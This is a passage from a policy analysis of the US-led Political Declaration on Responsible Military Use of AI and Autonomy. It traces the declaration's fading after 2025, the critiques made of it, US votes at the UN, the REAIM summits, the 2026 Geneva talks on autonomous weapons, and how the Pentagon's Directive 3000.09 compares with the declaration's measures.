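The endorsers had planned a second plenary for 2025 but had not yet chosen a place. There is no public record that it took place. Bruun and colleagues cover that year's main diplomacy on military AI, including the postponement of the third REAIM summit to February 2026. They mention the Declaration only as one of several initiatives in a report by the UN Secretary-General, whereas the previous year's SIPRI chapter gave it its own section. They could have missed a closed meeting, but a second plenary on the scale of the first would probably have left some public record, since the State Department publicised the first and officials gave interviews about it.

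In its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States under the Trump administration praised the Declaration's ten measures and presented it as a forum for governments to discuss "practical steps". It also warned against over-regulation and called the American approach to military AI "the gold standard". The submission did not mention the working groups or a date for another plenary. In its own submission, the European Union called the work under the Declaration "a valuable contribution" to the international debate.

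By the autumn, at least one major American statement on the subject no longer mentioned the Declaration. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for delivery to the General Assembly's First Committee on 27 October, again claimed the gold standard for responsible military use of AI and rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI. The Declaration creates no international body, so it would have been an easy example of the kind of cooperation that Washington still accepted.

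It is also unclear which office is now responsible for the Declaration. Stewart's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability had been in charge of it, but in July 2025 the State Department merged that bureau with the nonproliferation bureau to form a Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno described the merger in his Senate testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno, 2026). He also described a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security.

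None of the accounts cited here assigns the Declaration to either bureau, though the new one seems the better fit. Defence24's *Washington establishes Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) includes military applications of AI in the bureau's mandate, and Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) lists an Office of Disruptive Technology among its five divisions. The bureau's main task, though, is to counter the misuse of technology by adversaries such as China and Russia, while the endorsers' process was meant to help friendly governments manage their own systems.

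The declaration's text seems to have stayed on the State Department's main website for some time after the change of administration. Bruun and colleagues cite it there in their 2026 survey, though the page may no longer work. The announcements of the November 2023 launch and the first plenary are in the department's archive for 2021 to 2025, according to the references in Palayer and Bruun. Such archiving is routine when administrations change, so it is weak evidence about policy.

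Horowitz, who announced the count of 51 in January 2024 and has since left the Pentagon, offers the clearest outside judgment. In February 2026, he and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* of capacity-building work "previously done" under the Declaration and suggested that REAIM, led by middle powers, take over some of it. They also described the United States as "stepping back from leadership" in such forums. Their wording implies that the work had stopped, or at least faded. But they did not say that the process had formally ended, and there is no public record that the United States or the other endorsing states decided to end it.

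## Does the Declaration restrain anyone, including the United States?

No court or inspectorate enforces the Declaration, so it can restrain a government only if that government dislikes breaking a public promise, or if officials in its defence ministry can use the text to win arguments about testing and oversight. Critics doubt that either happens often, and some think the Declaration does harm.

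### Does it draw support away from a treaty?

Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots have worried since the launch that a foreign ministry under pressure to act on autonomous weapons could endorse the two-page text while giving up almost nothing, tell its parliament that it had done something, and stop pushing for a treaty. The United States responds that the Declaration runs alongside the Geneva talks and covers uses of AI that those talks leave out.

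Endorsing states have not, on the whole, lost interest in negotiations, as they should have if the campaigners were right. By September 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate in Geneva, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In November 2026 seven countries proposed negotiating a rulebook for these weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Five of them (Austria, Belgium, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama) had endorsed the Declaration. The other two were Brazil and Mexico.

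The United States does not appear to be using the Declaration to fend off a treaty, though the charge might fit it better than its partners because it was the one looking for an alternative. It opposed a treaty long before 2023. Its diplomats also did not mention the Declaration when they explained a vote against UN talks on military AI in late 2025, and they presumably would have if they were using it to resist a treaty.

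### Promises that nobody checks

The second objection is that the Declaration has no verification and no penalty. Defenders accept that this is true but point to the work of implementing it. The UN's description of the October 2024 side event calls the Declaration a "solutions-oriented set of ten concrete measures" and says that expert exchanges, shared practices and capacity-building give states a path to implementing them.

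A better reply is that a treaty on military AI would also be hard to verify. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but they cannot show whether an army tested its targeting software or trained its analysts to distrust it. An inspector would need the code, training data and test records, which armed forces guard closely, and the army could install a different version the day after the inspection. If inspection is that difficult, it may be more useful to help the people who run the tests learn from one another.

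The reply depends on the exchanges continuing, but the working groups have published nothing and the second plenary seems not to have happened. It also doesn't explain why the text calls for so little disclosure. A government could publish its policy on military AI, or the number of systems its senior officials reviewed in a year, without giving away anything an enemy could use. The February text at least called on states to publish their principles.

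The lack of checks matters more for some measures than others. An army wants missiles that hit their targets, so it has its own reasons to test them (measure I) and to train the people who fire them (measure G). It has less reason to slow down its targeting, spend money protecting civilians beyond what the law requires, or tell the public about its failures. States are most likely to break an unchecked promise in these areas, where the Declaration's wording is also weakest. They need only "consider" how AI could protect civilians, and they choose what information to release.

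### The absent rivals

Critics also say the governments that endorsed the Declaration were already willing to follow its principles. Most of the original endorsers belonged to NATO and had accepted very similar principles in 2021, while China, Russia, India and Iran did not endorse it. Defenders point to the variety of the other endorsers, from Malawi and Libya to Singapore and Israel.

A stronger answer to the absence of China and Russia is that most of the measures do not depend on reciprocity. A limit on the number of missiles is unattractive unless the rival accepts it too, but an army that tests its air defence software is less likely to shoot down its own aircraft whatever China does. The endorsing states can therefore still prevent accidents among themselves. This argument weakens as competition increases. If commanders believe that a rival is fielding AI faster, they may cut testing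 to save time, and then the absence of China and Russia does matter.

### Too many forums?

In June 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres published a report on military AI, drawing on 49 submissions, 31 of them from states. According to Bruun and colleagues, it lists the Declaration and the REAIM summits among existing initiatives, but also records the view that such efforts outside the UN, though useful, risk fragmentation and could undermine more inclusive ones. Guterres himself recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process".

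A small country may have one diplomat covering all of arms control, who cannot follow the talks in Geneva and New York, the REAIM summits and the Declaration at once. Competing texts also let each government pick the one that requires the least of it.

Endorsing the Declaration has not kept states from backing UN resolutions on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea, which both endorsed the Declaration, sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on the subject in 2024 and 2025. At least 30 of the 66 other states that co-sponsored the 2025 resolution had also endorsed the Declaration.

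Moving the subject into the UN did not end the old disagreements. When the First Committee took up the 2025 draft on 6 November, Russia called it an attempt to promote an exclusively Western approach built on the "so called concept of responsible use", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Iran called the idea of responsible application ambiguous and selective. Both governments attacked the concept at the centre of the Declaration in a forum where they had a full say, so disagreement probably caused some of the fragmentation rather than resulting from it.

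### Has any government changed its policy?

Endorsing states promised to release appropriate information about how they implement the Declaration's measures. The United States has published much that would count, including Directive 3000.09, its five ethical principles and the Responsible AI Toolkit. But the directive and the principles predate the Declaration, and the toolkit came out of the Pentagon's own programme, so the United States could meet most of the Declaration's terms without changing anything.

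The same problem affects the evidence from other NATO members. A German or Canadian policy on testing military AI might follow from the Declaration, from NATO's 2021 principles or from national plans that predate both. The evidence would be more convincing if a defence ministry that had no senior review of military AI created one after its country endorsed the Declaration, and gave the Declaration as the reason. Bruun and colleagues mention no such case in their 2025 survey. Such a case is most likely in a country that had no policy of its own in 2023, but these countries publish the least about their armed forces.

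### The American votes of December 2025

The United States wrote the Declaration, so its own conduct is the most telling test. In 2024 it voted for the General Assembly's resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, but on 1 December 2025 it voted against the next one, which passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, North Korea and Russia also voted against it, as did Israel, which had abstained in 2024. The same six countries except Belarus opposed the resolution on military AI that day, which passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United States and Israel were the only known endorsers of the Declaration to oppose either resolution.

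The resolution on autonomous weapons only called on the parties in Geneva to finish drafting the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". The 2024 version, which the United States supported, went further by setting up two days of consultations in New York. Bruun and colleagues give several likely causes for the American and Israeli shift, including the change of US administration, growing international tension and national objections to the wording.

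Two weeks before the First Committee voted, the United States' *Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2025) called the expert group in Geneva "the best forum for multilateral work" on these weapons, so the vote was not a rejection of that forum. It also welcomed Czechia as the eleventh state to endorse the American-backed draft articles, which restate existing law. The United States thus prefers a forum where it can block any outcome, and its objection may have been to the reference to future negotiations.

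The United States said in its *Explanation of vote* on the military AI resolution that it would reject all efforts by the UN "to assert control over AI". It warned that the resolution could be a first step towards a global regime with centralised control over the technology and American warfighters. It added that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

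The text they opposed only arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to all states as well as to companies, academics and campaigners. UN officials estimated the extra cost at about $78,000. The Dutch delegate told the committee that the sponsors wanted to go step by step and did "not presume a fixed endpoint". The American objection makes sense only as a fear of where the talks might lead. That fear had some basis, since the Secretary-General had asked for a process to tackle the whole subject. But the talks followed from the previous year's resolution, which had asked states for their views, and the Trump administration had submitted its own.

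None of the ten measures concerns votes at the UN, so neither vote broke any of them. But in the six commitments, endorsing states promise to support other efforts towards responsible use and to engage the rest of the world. Voting against three days of talks is hard to reconcile with those promises. Still, each government decides which efforts deserve its support, and the American diplomats said they welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN".

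### From Seoul to A Coruña

The REAIM summits offered that kind of engagement. They are not part of the UN, their documents are not binding, and American allies started them. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States was among some 60 countries that endorsed the Blueprint for Action, according to Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, the United States and China both declined to endorse the outcome document, Pathways to Action.

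Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit backed its joint declaration at first, and the United States and China were among those that did not. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counted 40 by late February, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul document and more than 50 for the one from The Hague. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported from the summit that strains between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, gave a different reason, that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

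The document was "more concrete" than the Seoul text, but according to RSIS it left out three of the five core recommendations from the Global Commission on REAIM, the expert body that the first summit had set up. The United States may have objected to the document because it went further than the Seoul text. Hostility to the UN cannot explain the refusal.

The US refusal at A Coruña is better evidence of an American retreat than the votes in New York, because a government can distrust the UN and still want common standards among friendly armed forces, which is roughly the idea behind the Declaration. In February 2026 the United States turned down a non-binding text of that sort, even though it had launched the Declaration at the first summit in the same series. The refusal broke none of the Declaration's measures, but other endorsing states could reasonably wonder how much the commitment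 to promote responsible use still meant to the US government.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so countries had to decide what should follow. On 4 September, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that American and Russian resistance might prevent any agreement. A day later, after failing for a decade to define lethal autonomous weapons, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines them, a first step towards possible treaty talks, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

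It did not settle whether to negotiate. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict mandate under which experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and report a draft protocol that year. The United States largely preferred to let individual states impose their own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Britain did not back the Irish-led statement either. When the review conference opened on 16 November, Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) cited a Stop Killer Robots count of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. The campaign put the opponents at about a dozen, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

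The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. It did not decide whether the accord would bind anyone, so the United States avoided a commitment to binding rules. Activists blamed both Washington and Moscow for the weak wording, though ABC News says advocacy groups complained mostly about Russian obstruction. The convention works by consensus, so the mandate needed US agreement, and the United States can still block whatever the experts produce.

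American resistance to binding rules is consistent with the Declaration, which is non-binding and leaves control to national governments. It is also close to the American position of 2021, when the Biden administration proposed a code of conduct. The US position on a treaty has changed less since January 2025 than the votes in New York suggest.

### Could the Declaration hold the Pentagon to its own rules?

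In its 2025 explanation of vote, the Trump administration still claimed credit for the documents behind the Declaration, saying that the Pentagon was the first military to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI in military operations. But in June 2026 the president ordered an update to the autonomy policy, Directive 3000.09. Whether an update conflicts with the Declaration would depend on what it removes, because most of the directive's requirements are much stricter than the Declaration's closest measures.

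| Requirement in the 2023 directive | Closest measure | What the measure would still ask if the Pentagon dropped the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviews by named senior officials | C | Oversight by some senior officials, with no set number of reviews |
| Legal reviews before development and fielding | B | "Appropriate steps", which could be training in the law |
| Realistic tests and monitoring in service | I | Testing for the defined uses throughout the system's life, to a standard the Pentagon sets |
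| Adequate training for operators | G | Enough training to understand what the system can and cannot do |
| Attacks that end within the intended time and area | J | "Appropriate safeguards" of the Pentagon's choosing |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | None | Nothing specific |

Ending all testing or operator training would plainly conflict with the Declaration. Replacing the under secretaries with a single lower-ranking official, or cutting two reviews to one, probably would not. A speech that puts speed ahead of caution would not conflict with it, because the Declaration governs only what armed forces do.

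The last row of the table matters most because it shows that the November text dropped the February text's promise of human judgment. In Geneva in 2025, Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that humanitarian law already implies a requirement for human control and judgment. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States disagreed, accepting control and judgment as useful guidance for complying with the law but denying that they are existing legal requirements. If that view is right, the explicit American requirement for human judgment over autonomous weapons rests on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. Other governments could have cited the February promise against such a change, but the November text leaves them only the general language about a responsible human chain of command.
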